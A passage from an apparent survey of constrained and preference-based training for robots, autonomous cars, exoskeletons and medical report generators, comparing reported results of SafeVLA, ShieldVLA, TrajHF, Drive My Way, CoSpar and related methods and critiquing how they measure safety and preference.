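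Training can only discourage events that occur during training, so the team built scenes to provoke them. The scenes drew on 150,000 computer-generated homes and a library of 800,000 objects, and included narrow corners, crowded shelves and other hazards. When the team trained the object-finding robot under the same constraint but in simple one-room scenes without these hazards, its cost on the normal test rose from 1.85 to 5.01 and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%.

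The limit was 20% of the violations per attempt that FLaRe, a method that trains only for success, still committed at the end of its training. For finding objects, that allowed about 2.3 violations per attempt. The limit was therefore based on how often another policy committed violations, not on a safety standard or a view of what a household would accept.

| Method | Finding: success, cost | Picking up: success, cost | Fetching: success, cost |
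|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0%, 13.5 | 86.0%, 10.3 | 14.0%, 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| FLaRe with costs subtracted from the reward | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Over the three tasks, SafeVLA's total cost was 83.58% below FLaRe's, and its average success rate was 81% compared with 78%, so the limit on harm did not reduce success in this case. The usual alternative, a weighted reward (third row), lowered the success rate on two tasks and did not improve safety on the other. Zhang and colleagues also tried a range of fixed penalties, and none that met the cost limit succeeded as often as the version with an adjustable multiplier.

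The safer behaviour held up when the robot could not do its job. In scenes designed to make nearly every attempt fail, FLaRe's average cost was 71.7, mostly from repeated collisions, and SafeVLA's was 2.2. Unfamiliar surroundings had a larger effect on the harder task. When the team changed the colours in the scene, the cost of fetching rose from 9.0 to 15.3. (The paper gives the starting figure as 8.08 in one table and 8.98 in another.)

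Even in familiar surroundings, the fetching robot averaged at least eight violations per attempt. These could be serious or trivial, because touching a lit stove and bumping into a door each count as one violation. The reported limits apply to the total, so training can still trade one kind of harm for another. The constrained problem allows a separate limit for each kind of event, and using separate limits would prevent this. A developer could then set the limit for touching lit stoves close to zero and tolerate a few bumps into doors.

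### When an average hides a disaster

The limit applies to the average cost across attempts. Suppose the limit is 3, and a robot has a cost of 2 in 999 of 1,000 attempts and a cost of 1,000 in the remaining one. Its average cost is 2.998, so it meets the limit.

One response is to redefine cost as 1 for an attempt that includes a serious accident and 0 for any other attempt. A limit of 0.001 on the average cost then allows one accident per 1,000 attempts. But robots that make a million attempts a year could have 1,000 accidents and still comply. Checking such a limit also takes a lot of testing. After 200 attempts without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

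Zhang and colleagues looked at the worst attempts as well as the average. They report that no SafeVLA attempt had a cost above 10, and that the cost of its worst attempt was one thirty-fifth that of FLaRe's. These results presumably come from one of the easier tasks, since the average cost of fetching was already 8. They are good evidence that SafeVLA reduced the number of very bad attempts, but the training objective doesn't require that reduction.

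*VLSA* (2025) argues that this kind of reinforcement learning makes safety a soft objective, because nothing enforces the limit once the robot is working. It instead adds a separate layer that needs no training and checks the policy's actions against explicit physical constraints while the robot moves. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the constrained training but takes its costs from a video model that predicts the results of the robot's actions. The policy can then learn from predicted accidents, which avoids some of the risk of learning from real ones.

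### ShieldVLA: reward or recovery

Tayal and Nambi's answer to the problem of averages is to ask, at each moment, whether the robot can still stay safe. The idea comes from a branch of control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It starts with a safety margin ℓ(s), which is positive when the situation s is safe and negative when it is not. For a moving robot, the margin could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the clearance it must keep. Leaving out a discount on later moments, the value of a situation is the worst margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

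$$V(s) = \max_\pi\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.3 m from a wall and can brake at 1 m/s². It is 1 m from the wall, so its current margin is 0.7 m. At 1 m/s it can stop within 0.5 m, which leaves a margin of 0.2 m, so V is positive. At 2 m/s it needs 2 m to stop and will hit the wall whatever it does, so V is negative, even though the robot starts with the same 0.7 m margin and has not yet violated the constraint.

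V is the minimum margin over time, so good moments can't make up for a bad one. Margins of 0.7, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.6 average 0.35, but their minimum is −0.1.

ShieldVLA trains a network Q to estimate this value for a given camera image and action. With γ as a discount factor just below 1 and s′ as the next situation, the network learns to satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}$$

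The estimate then determines which objective the policy trains on. Where Q is above a small buffer δ, the policy trains with PPO on the task reward alone. Otherwise, training ignores the reward and pushes the policy towards actions with a higher Q. A coefficient sets the strength of this push and, much like a Lagrange multiplier, rises when the average cost exceeds a budget. The coefficient has no effect in situations that the network classifies as safe.

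The margins come from a vision-language model that scores camera images against a safety checklist, so nobody has to label each moment by hand.

Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA in five simulated benchmarks. In Dubins-VL, a car seen from above steers around obstacles. In TurtleBot-Nav, a small wheeled robot drives to a coloured ball. Two other benchmarks use SafeVLA's finding and fetching tasks. In Franka-Reach, an arm reaches past an upright cylinder.

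| Benchmark | Success, SafeVLA → ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA → ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 0.22 → 0.32 | 2.66 → 1.30 |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 0.34 → 0.54 | 14.6 → 6.90 |
| Finding objects | 0.59 → 0.68 | 1.82 → 1.44 |
| Fetching objects | 0.34 → 0.49 | 8.98 → 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach | 0.34 → 0.45 | 13.4 → 3.50 |

The paper reports that ShieldVLA had a 57% lower cost on average and a success rate 0.13 higher. The success figure matches the table, but the costs in the table give an average reduction of about 47% across the benchmarks, or 55% if the costs are added up before calculating the reduction. ShieldVLA was better on both measures in every benchmark, and three training runs with different random seeds gave similar results.

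An attempt counts as a success here only if it reaches the goal without a single violation, a stricter standard than in SafeVLA's own tests. That is probably why SafeVLA's success rate at finding objects is 59% in this table and 86.5% in the earlier one. If the two tests are otherwise alike, about a quarter of SafeVLA's attempts found the object but did something unsafe on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for this gap between success and safety. ShieldVLA did not close the gap either, since 32% to 68% of its attempts failed or included a violation.

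Tayal and Nambi also tested the learned estimate without the switch on TurtleBot-Nav, using it as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty in every situation. The cost was 7.80, about half of SafeVLA's 14.6, but the success rate was only 0.33. With the switch, the cost was 6.90 and the success rate was 0.54. Most of the safety gain therefore came from estimating future danger, and most of the gain in success came from leaving the policy alone when it was safe.

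ShieldVLA also makes trade-offs between safety and success. In another test, Tayal and Nambi replaced the checklist scores with a plain signal for whether the robot collided. The cost fell from 6.90 to 2.80 on TurtleBot-Nav and from 3.50 to 1.20 on Franka-Reach, but success dropped to 0.31 and 0.25. Someone who put safety strictly first would choose the plain signal for those two tasks, but they prefer the checklist because the robot succeeds more often with it. VisionCBF, a runtime filter in the same comparison, had a slightly lower cost than ShieldVLA at finding objects, 1.22 against 1.44, but succeeded in only 24% of attempts.

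### Guarantees and learned estimates

In theory, reachability does guarantee that if V is zero or higher, some policy exists that will never violate the constraint from that point on. Tayal and Nambi prove that repeated updates with their formula converge to a single answer if the computer can store and update a separate value for each situation and action.

A robot with a camera meets far too many situations for that, so a network has to estimate Q from a limited number of attempts. The margins it learns from are also estimates. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that the proof does not fully apply, and call their safety claims "empirical rather than formal". They measured how often the policy stayed safe in 200 simulated test episodes per benchmark.

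Mistakes in the estimate can also be especially harmful in this design. Suppose the network wrongly rates swinging the arm beside a glass lamp as safe. Training then applies no safety penalty and reinforces whatever finishes the task. A constant penalty would still discourage the resulting collisions. The network learns where danger begins only from places the robot has visited, so it is most likely to be wrong about rare hazards.

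A larger buffer δ gives some protection. On Dubins-VL, raising it from 0 to 0.15 cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.08, while the success rate barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.41. These figures come from a separate test and do not fit well with the main result for the same benchmark. Even when a safe policy exists, training may not find it. ShieldVLA uses its estimate only during training, so nothing checks the finished policy's actions when it runs.

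### Smooth motion as something to prefer

Not every aspect of good movement needs a limit. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothVLA*, treat smoothness as a preference among successful attempts. They had found that reinforcement learning on success alone made a robot arm jerkier. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, average jerk was 0.374 m/s³ after imitation learning and 0.402 m/s³ after reinforcement learning. Their reward for an attempt is

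$$R = I_{\text{success}}\,\big(1 - 0.2 \times \text{average jerk}\big)$$

where $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the robot finishes the task and 0 if it fails. A successful attempt with a jerk of 0.4 earns 0.92, and one with a jerk of 0.3 earns 0.94. A failure earns 0, however gentle it was.

The policy trains with GRPO, so how much smoothness matters depends on the other attempts in the group. If four attempts succeed with rewards of 0.94, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91, their advantages run from +1.34 to −1.34, and the whole update favors smoother motion. If the last attempt fails instead, the three successes get advantages of +0.60, +0.58 and +0.55, and the failure gets −1.73. The update then mainly reinforces success, and smoothness has almost no effect.

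The method made motion 13.8% smoother than standard reinforcement learning did, without lowering the success rate. On one set of LIBERO tasks, the success rate was 85.6% with the smoothness term and 84.5% without it. Averaged over those tasks and versions with changed instructions, lighting, backgrounds or layouts, the success rate was 54.1% with the term and 48.2% without it.

A preference works well at ordinary levels of jerk, where a little less is a little better and there is no obvious point at which a movement becomes unacceptable. Extreme jerk is unacceptable, but an attempt with a jerk of 4 m/s³, ten times the usual level, would still earn 0.2 for finishing, more than a robot would earn for stopping gently when it ran into trouble. The paper's title refers to "physical constraints", but the reward has no maximum jerk. A developer could add one to protect the motors or people nearby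 and keep the preference for smoothness below that limit.

### Steering a car back to where its planner is safe

In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) apply a similar idea to a finished driving planner. They divide driving situations into three groups by what the planner can handle. The feasible set contains situations from which the planner, left to drive on its own, will never crash or leave the road. The recoverable set contains situations outside the feasible set from which some correction could bring the car safely back into it. In the rest, the car is already in trouble or can't return safely to the feasible set.

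The method leaves the planner's network unchanged and adds a second network that corrects its output:

$$\pi_{\text{edited}}(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

Here δ is the correction, and g is a switch that is 1 during a recovery and 0 otherwise. Training rewards the correction for returning the car to the feasible set, and the reward shrinks by 1% for every step this takes. Unlike ShieldVLA's estimate, the switch is also used while the car drives. One network, F, estimates whether the planner is safe on its own, and another, G, estimates whether recovery is possible. The correction starts when F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and it ends when F rises above 0.9.

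Guan and Li tested the method in simulation on 1,708 scenarios from the nuPlan dataset and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning that retrained the whole planner for safety.

| | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios made unsafe | Unsafe scenarios in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | – | – | 244 |
| Whole planner retrained | 111 of 244 | 593 of 1,464 | 726 |
| Recoverability editing | 117 of 244 | 13 of 1,464 | 140 |

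The paper reports a 48% reduction in safety incidents, which counts only the repairs. With the 13 new failures included, the reduction is about 43%. Retraining the whole planner repaired almost as many scenarios but tripled the total number of unsafe ones. Both methods learned only from scenarios in which the planner had failed, and retraining might have done less damage if the training data had also included ordinary driving. Still, the comparison shows the benefit of leaving the planner alone where it already works. In the scenarios that were safe to begin with, the correction was active only 1.19% of the time.

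Guan and Li prove that the edited planner stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves the car in one of the two sets. The proof assumes that both sets are known exactly and that each action has one predictable result. In the experiments, networks estimated the sets, and F learned from simulated drives of limited length, so "never crashes" in practice meant "did not crash before the simulation ended". The 127 scenarios that stayed unsafe and the 13 new failures don't contradict the theorem, because its assumptions did not hold.

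The definition of harm matters as much as the method. In one of Guan and Li's examples, the car approaches a red light as another vehicle pulls into its path. The original planner slows down and collides, while the edited one accelerates from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s and gets past with about half a metre to spare. They count only collisions and departures from the road as unsafe, so the constraint would not have stopped the car from running the light. The other vehicle also repeated its recorded movements without reacting to the car, as in NAVSIM.

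### A floor on sensitivity

In medical imaging, the natural safety constraint would be a minimum sensitivity (also called recall), the share of patients with a condition whose reports mention it. The rewards for report generators described earlier use weights instead. *RadHiera* gives dangerous conditions a larger weight, and Chen and colleagues let a hospital adjust the balance between precision and recall. With either method, enough correct findings elsewhere can offset the penalty for missing a pneumothorax.

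A constrained version would maximise precision, subject to a floor for each dangerous condition c:

$$\max_\pi\ \text{precision}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{recall}_c(\pi) \ge 0.95$$

Each condition would have its own multiplier, which would rise whenever the model missed more than 5% of that condition's cases. If 40 of 1,000 patients had a pneumothorax, the model could miss up to two of them. The model would also raise more false alarms, but how many more would be known only after training. A hospital could approximate this without new training by using Chen and colleagues' model at the most precise setting that reaches the required recall. That setting applies to every condition, so false alarms would increase for minor ones too.

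Such a floor would apply only to the average, so a model could reach 95% overall and still miss most of the small pneumothoraces, or most of those in patients too ill to stand for the X-ray. Separate floors for these groups would help, but each group has few cases from which to measure sensitivity. Even with all 40 patients, finding 38 is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 83% to 99%. Labels taken from archived reports would also leave out the cases that radiologists missed.

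## The passenger's, patient's or user's own preferences

Ruling out harmful actions still leaves many acceptable ones. A car waiting to turn across traffic can take the first safe gap or wait for a longer one, and a robot can fold a shirt in half or in thirds. Trained raters and computed scores apply the same standard to everyone. Supporters of asking the individual argue that no single safe option is best, and that the choice affects the person in the car or the exoskeleton.

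Averaging people's preferences can also produce behaviour that nobody wants. Suppose half of a company's passengers like the car to stay 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front and the other half like 3.5 seconds. Training that minimises the squared distance to all of these choices settles on 2.5 seconds. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe recorded driving as a mixture of this kind. Each style k has its own distribution of trajectories $P_k$ and makes up a share $w_k$ of the data:

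$$P_{\text{data}}(x) = \sum_k w_k\, P_k(x)$$

A planner that imitates the whole mixture of driving styles tends to learn the most common ones, so it is of little use to a passenger who prefers a rare style.

### How people want to be driven

The obvious way to learn a passenger's preferences is to record how they drive. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether people want a car that drives as they do. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simple simulator with a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals. In a later session they rode as passengers through four situations, such as changing lanes behind a slow car or turning left at a junction. The simulated car handled each situation in four styles: the participant's own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery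 and smoothed the recordings so that people would not recognise their own driving.

Participants rated each ride for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The team also scored each style's defensiveness using measurements such as following distance and turning speed. On average, people preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Yet 80% to 93% of them, depending on the situation, preferred the style they thought was closest to their own. However, 46% to 67% failed to identify their own driving. The defensiveness of the style they took for their own correlated strongly with that of the style they preferred (r = 0.86) and much less with that of their actual driving (r = 0.40).

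Not everyone preferred defensive driving. Six of the fifteen people preferred their own style in all four situations, and the difference was significant in only two of them. In one situation, people's own driving was on average more defensive than the style they chose. The significance test treats each person's answers in different situations as independent, which probably overstates the certainty. People may also have judged that a ride resembled their own driving because they liked the ride.

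Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, studied where people want a car to position itself in its lane and how hard they want it to corner, using a simulator that moves with the car. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 experienced each driving style twice, once in dry weather and once in rain, on five kilometres of rural road with more than 30 bends and four oncoming lorries.

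The team based three of the styles on measurements of real drivers. The passive style cornered most gently and moved about 20 cm away from oncoming lorries. The second kept to the centre of the lane, and the third, a sporty style, cut corners. The fourth ride replayed the participant's own steering, which the researchers had recorded without telling the participant. Software controlled the speed throughout.

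| Style | Ride comfort (out of 10) | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 | 8.34 | 3.95 |
| Lane centre | 7.92 | 7.94 | 3.89 |
| Own steering, replayed | 7.06 | 6.96 | 3.55 |
| Sporty | 5.80 | 5.73 | 3.04 |

Only 18% of people clearly recognised the replay as their own driving. Only 15% saw clear differences in how the styles reacted to oncoming traffic, yet the lorries made people significantly less relaxed in every style except the passive one. Ratings collected during the ride showed this preference, which an interview about driving style would probably have missed.

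The replay's low ratings may be partly due to the simulator. Half the participants had never used one, so their recorded steering may have been clumsier than their normal driving. Haselberger and colleagues also point out that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether people prefer their own driving style, and that passengers may accept livelier driving once they trust automated cars.

Even so, both studies suggest that a car that drives exactly as someone does can still make them uncomfortable as a passenger. Suppose a woman follows 1.5 seconds behind other cars when she drives but feels at ease as a passenger only at 2.5 seconds. With more recordings of her driving, a model that imitates her gets better at keeping the 1.5-second gap, but the developer can't discover the mistake from those recordings. The developer has to let her ride in the car and either ask her to compare rides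 or record when she intervenes. Because preferences also varied between situations, her answer about following distance may not apply at junctions.

### TrajHF: a style chosen from recordings

TrajHF, the method that Li and colleagues propose, adapts a planner to a driving style. It starts with a diffusion planner that has learned from ordinary driving and trains it further on 66,693 frames of "aggressive" driving from the carmaker Li Auto. For each frame, the planner generates eight trajectories, and a program scores each one by its closeness to the recorded trajectory:

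$$R = -0.5 \times (\text{average position error}) - 0.5 \times (\text{error at the end point})$$

If the recorded driver overtook a cyclist, a plan that also overtakes is closer to the recording, so it gets a higher reward than a plan that stays behind. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages, and an extra imitation term keeps the planner close to its original behaviour.

People influence this training beforehand, through the choice of recordings, and no one judges the planner's outputs while it runs. The team first tried to label driving styles by hand, which took too long. They then used records of drivers taking over from the automated system, sorted into six classes such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", to identify situations where style matters. Rules select the important frames in those situations, and inspectors check a random sample. The feedback therefore determines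 which drivers the planner copies. A passenger might prefer a plan that overtakes more gently than the recorded driver did, but the reward would penalize it for the difference.

Five professional annotators compared plans from before and after reinforcement learning in 199 scenes where the original planner had clearly missed the intended style. They judged the trained planner's plan to fit the style at least as well in 75% of comparisons, against 65% for ordinary imitation of the same recordings. Both figures count ties as successes, so the share of plans that improved may be lower. On a test set of ordinary driving, reinforcement learning lowered the average distance error from 1.04 to 0.91, while imitation raised it to 1.23. But the trained planner's proposals for the aggressive scenes became less varied, which leaves fewer alternatives to choose from.

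The annotators judged whether a plan looked aggressive, not whether they would want to ride in the car. The study also provides little evidence about safety. Its PDMS of 94.0 appears to be the planner's score before any style training, with a selection step that chose from 100 candidate plans.

### Drive My Way: a profile and an instruction

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the planner a profile of the user's lasting habits and a sentence in everyday language, such as "I'm in a rush", that describes what the user wants at the moment.

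Thirty drivers completed a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. Each then drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. One network converts the questionnaire into a list of numbers $z_p$, and another does the same for a short stretch of driving, $z_b$. Training makes the two lists similar when they come from the same driver. With sim as the measure of similarity and τ as a constant, the loss for driver m is

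$$\mathcal{L}^m = -\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z_p^m,\, z_b^m)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,\text{sim}(z_p^j,\, z_b^m)/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability of matching the driving to the right questionnaire. With 25 drivers, random guessing gives a probability of 1/25 and a loss of 3.2. When the networks give the right driver a probability of 50%, the loss falls to 0.69.

The planner takes the profile numbers as an input and makes small changes to the speed and steering of an existing planner, SimLingo. GRPO reinforces changes that bring the car closer to what that driver did. To make profiles matter, the method also trains on each scene with the profile of the least similar driver, after scaling the recorded action to suit that person. (The ratio printed in the paper would scale the action in the wrong direction, which may be a misprint.)

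Instructions use a different reward:

$$R = w_s R_{\text{safety}} + w_e R_{\text{efficiency}} + w_c R_{\text{comfort}}$$

The safety term is 1 if the time to collision stays above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The comfort term is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. The efficiency term is highest at a preferred speed. For each instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5 proposes the weights, thresholds and speed, and human experts revise them.

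Wang and colleagues tested the planner on Bench2Drive but ended each route at the first collision, so the scores are not comparable with those of TakeAD and TakeVLA.

| Instruction | Driving score | Success rate | Average speed | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 79.5 | 67.4% | 7.72 m/s | 26.9 s |
| Neutral | 82.0 | 71.0% | 6.34 m/s | 40.8 s |
| Conservative | 82.7 | 71.6% | 6.18 m/s | 47.4 s |

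SimLingo, the planner it started from, scored about 78 whatever the instruction, slightly below even the aggressive setting. A version with fixed reward weights scored about 82 in all three styles, but its average speed hardly changed between them. Making the car respond more strongly to an aggressive instruction therefore lowered its success rate by about four percentage points compared with the conservative one.

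In the user study, ten evaluators compared a driver's own recordings with the planner's imitation of that driver and rated the similarity from 1 to 10. The team had trained the planner on 25 drivers and held out the other five. The planner's average ratings were 8.7 and 8.3 for two of the training drivers, and 7.8 and 8.0 for two of the held-out drivers. An earlier method, which adjusts the balance between speed and comfort for each user, received ratings between 3.5 and 6.2 for the same four drivers.

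The results for held-out drivers are the most impressive, because the planner's only information about them came from their questionnaires. But the questionnaire includes demographic details, and a planner trained on 25 drivers could learn crude associations. If the youngest drivers in the training data happened to be the fastest, a cautious 20-year-old might get a car that drives aggressively.

None of these ratings shows whether the drivers liked the result. Resemblance to the user's own driving counts as success in both the reward for lasting habits and the study of those habits, although Basu and colleagues had found that many people prefer a style other than their own. Testing satisfaction would require the thirty drivers to return as passengers and choose between their own style and others without knowing which was which.

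A second study in the paper provides some unplanned evidence about personal preferences. Five evaluators scored clips on how well the car followed the instruction, on efficiency and comfort, and on perceived safety. Two of them scored conservative clips higher than aggressive ones in every situation and for every planner, and the other three did the reverse. This split appeared even for SimLingo, which drove much the same way under each instruction. The evaluators' own preferences probably influenced the scores, and averaging all five would hide the split.

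### Tuning an exoskeleton to its wearer

The wearer of an exoskeleton directly feels the effect of every adjustment. Wandercraft's Atalante is a motorised frame that moves the legs of people who have difficulty walking. Researchers sometimes tune such devices by measuring how much energy the wearer uses, but Atalante does the walking itself, so energy use is a poor guide to comfort. Each trial also takes the wearer's time and effort, which rules out the thousands of comparisons that a neural network might need.

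Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, designed a method called CoSpar for this situation. It treats comfort as an unknown function f of settings such as step length, and assumes that similar settings feel similar. One answer therefore also provides information about nearby settings. Each round has four steps:

1. The program draws at random one comfort function that fits the answers so far.
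2. The exoskeleton walks with the setting that this function rates highest.
3. The wearer says whether the trial felt better or worse than the last one, and can suggest a change, such as a longer step.
4. The program updates its estimate, and counts a suggested setting as better than the one just tried.

To allow for inconsistent answers, CoSpar uses a close relative of the Bradley-Terry formula. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution and σ as the amount of noise in the wearer's judgement, the probability of preferring setting a to setting b is

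$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(a) - f(b)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

In early rounds, many different functions fit the answers, so the program tries varied settings. As answers accumulate, the functions that fit become more alike, and the program concentrates its trials around the settings the wearer likes. Three people each used the method for 20 trials to choose a step length, and it settled on similar but distinct values.

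CoSpar becomes impractical with more settings because it keeps an estimate for every combination. Six settings with ten values each make a million combinations. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced LineCoSpar to avoid this. Each round, LineCoSpar draws a random line through the best combination so far and estimates only the combinations on that line and those that already have feedback. With ten combinations per line, round 20 involves at most 48. In simulations, the method found good combinations within about 20 rounds when the simulated user could also suggest changes.

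Six able-bodied people then tuned six settings, including step width and pelvis tilt. Most preferred gaits that scored well on a measure of dynamic stability, or balance that depends on continued movement. One person's choices fitted measures of static stability, or balance that would hold if they stopped moving. A gait chosen by majority vote would probably have suited this person badly. The results may not carry over to the people Atalante is meant for, some of whom have little feeling in their legs and may judge a gait by how secure their upper body feels.

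Later studies were designed to learn more from each answer. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025), people compared 12 pairs of assistance patterns, then repeated some comparisons to validate the choice. The researchers chose the number 12 after a pilot study, to avoid tiring people or making them forget the options. Twelve answers could in theory identify one pattern among 4,096, but only if the wearer made no mistakes.

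Developers can also pool data from many wearers so that each new wearer has fewer questions to answer. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) instead learns from a single wearer during use, because collecting data from many people is expensive. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) reuses one wearer's answers across different operating conditions. According to the paper, studies with people are still needed to show whether this reduces the number of trials. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (2026) notes that the benefits of assistance depend partly on how the wearer adapts to it, so a preference from the first day may be out of date a week later.

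### Folding clothes in a preferred way

A household robot has to learn whole movements, not just a few settings. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Moletta, Welle and Kragic, 2026) compares several preference losses on two real robot arms that fold clothes. Cloth is hard to simulate accurately, and a folding style is easier to show than to describe.

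The team defined three ways to fold each of three types of garment, which made nine tasks. For each task, a reference policy first learned one of the other styles from 100 demonstrations. Preference training then used 60 demonstrations of the desired style and 60 of the remaining style, which counted as unwanted.

The policies use diffusion, so the losses replace exact probabilities with errors in predicting noise. Let g be the reference policy's error on a demonstration minus the trained policy's error, so that g is positive when training has made that demonstration easier to reproduce. In its standard form, the DPO loss for a desired demonstration w and an unwanted one l is

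$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big)$$

KTO scores each demonstration individually as desired or unwanted. Relative preference optimization (RPO) compares each desired demonstration with all the unwanted ones in the batch, and gives more weight to pairs whose camera images look alike. The new method, RKO, adds weights like RPO's to KTO. The weights are meant to focus training on moments when the scenes look alike but the right actions differ. For example, two folding styles may begin with the same grasp and differ only in where the robot puts the sleeve down.

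The score is the share of picking and placing steps that the robot completed correctly, averaged here over the three styles for each type of garment. The robot made ten attempts at each task.

| Method | Trousers | Sleeves | T-shirts | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the desired style | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| RPO | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
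| RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

DPO did worse than imitation on four of the nine tasks, although Moletta and colleagues write that preference methods consistently beat imitation. One likely reason is that the two demonstrations in a pair show different moments, with the cloth in different positions. The robot corrections that Xia and colleagues collected had a similar problem. RKO beat imitation on all nine tasks, but its lead over KTO is small enough to be due to chance, given how much the scores varied between attempts.

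The preference methods also had more data than the imitation baseline, which did not learn from the unwanted demonstrations or start from the same reference policy. Some of their advantage may come from the extra folding data. RKO needs enough examples to work well, and with only 20 desired demonstrations it did worst of all the methods on one trousers task.

The "preferences" were styles that the researchers chose in advance, and no user rated the folded clothes. Copying demonstrations is less of a problem here than in driving, because people can look at a folded shirt and see whether it is what they want. The effort could be a bigger obstacle, since sixty demonstrations of 24 to 29 seconds each take nearly half an hour of continuous folding by remote control for one type of garment, not counting the time to lay the clothes out again.

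### Radiologists and patients

In medical imaging, the user is usually a doctor, but the results affect the patient. Some methods already adapt to the doctor. SPA learns how each clinician outlines the optic cup, and two of the report generators trained on computed scores have a setting for the balance between fluency and accuracy, or between precision and recall.

Some of a radiologist's preferences are harmless, such as the order of findings in a report or the brightness of an image. Other habits affect care, such as drawing the optic cup too large. A report generator that learned from a radiologist's edits could pick up both kinds. It could learn to change "no pneumothorax" to "pneumothorax is absent", which is a matter of style, and also to leave out small nodules, which changes what the next doctor knows.

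Patients could reasonably judge whether a report explains their result clearly. They usually can't judge whether the report is correct, and they might prefer a reassuring report to an accurate one, so their preferences would be a poor reward for the findings.

### When a preference puts others at risk

The case for following the user's preferences is strongest when the user bears the risk. An exoskeleton wearer who chooses a longer step is the person most likely to fall. A car passenger who chooses an aggressive style also puts other people at risk, who have no say in the choice. In one example from Li and colleagues, pedestrians or cyclists and a parked vehicle are ahead of the car, and another vehicle is approaching in the opposite lane. The original planner stays behind the people on the road. After style training, it uses the opposite lane to pass them. This saves the passenger a few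 seconds but also endangers the people being passed and the oncoming driver.

Drive My Way changes its safety standard to suit the user, using a lower time-to-collision threshold for aggressive instructions. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second, 25 metres behind a stationary vehicle, would hit it in 2.5 seconds. The car would lose the safety reward with a threshold of 3 seconds but get the full reward with a threshold of 2 seconds. The effect of aggressive instructions also varies between people, which the average scores don't show. In emergency-braking scenes, an aggressive instruction lowered the driving score from 95.1 to 84.0 for one driver whose usual style was already fast, but by only one to two points for three others.

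Wang and colleagues limit the personalisation. GPT-5 sets the initial values within preset upper bounds for each style, experts review those values, and the planner can make only small changes to SimLingo's actions. TrajHF's imitation term similarly discourages large departures from the original planner. These measures make extreme behaviour less likely, but safety is still either one term in a weighted sum or absent from the reward.

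The exoskeleton studies use a firmer limit. Engineers calculate a library of gaits in advance that meet conditions for stable walking, and the wearer's answers only determine which of these the device uses. In general terms, if S is the set of acceptable behaviours and $r_u$ is the reward learned from user u, the system chooses

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in S}\ r_u(y)$$

The set of allowed options, S, is the same for everyone, so even a very strong preference can't add an unsafe one. For a car, S could exclude overtaking when an oncoming vehicle is too close, and the passenger could still choose how long to wait once it has passed. Ensuring that S contains only safe options is much harder on a road than in a library of gaits, because a manoeuvre's safety depends on what other people do. Someone must also decide how cautious S should be, and the passenger is a poor choice because pedestrians bear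 part of the risk.

Passengers' preferences may conflict less with other people's safety than recordings of their driving suggest. If many aggressive drivers want a gentler ride when they are passengers, a car that copies their driving endangers others without giving its passenger what they want. Asking passengers what kind of ride they want would then be better for them and for others. Some passengers will still want to go faster than is safe, especially when they are late. Neither TrajHF nor Drive My Way addresses who would be responsible if a driving style the passenger chose contributed to a crash.

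## Whether automatic judges can replace human labels

Passengers, pathologists and robot operators can each answer only a limited number of questions. Wu and colleagues describe the usual trade-off between people, who supply good labels in small numbers, and a pretrained model, which can label large datasets cheaply. For images and driving scenes, that model is often a vision-language model. Such a judge doesn't need a fixed formula like PDMS, so it could in principle recognise that a car should cross a solid line to get round a fallen tree.

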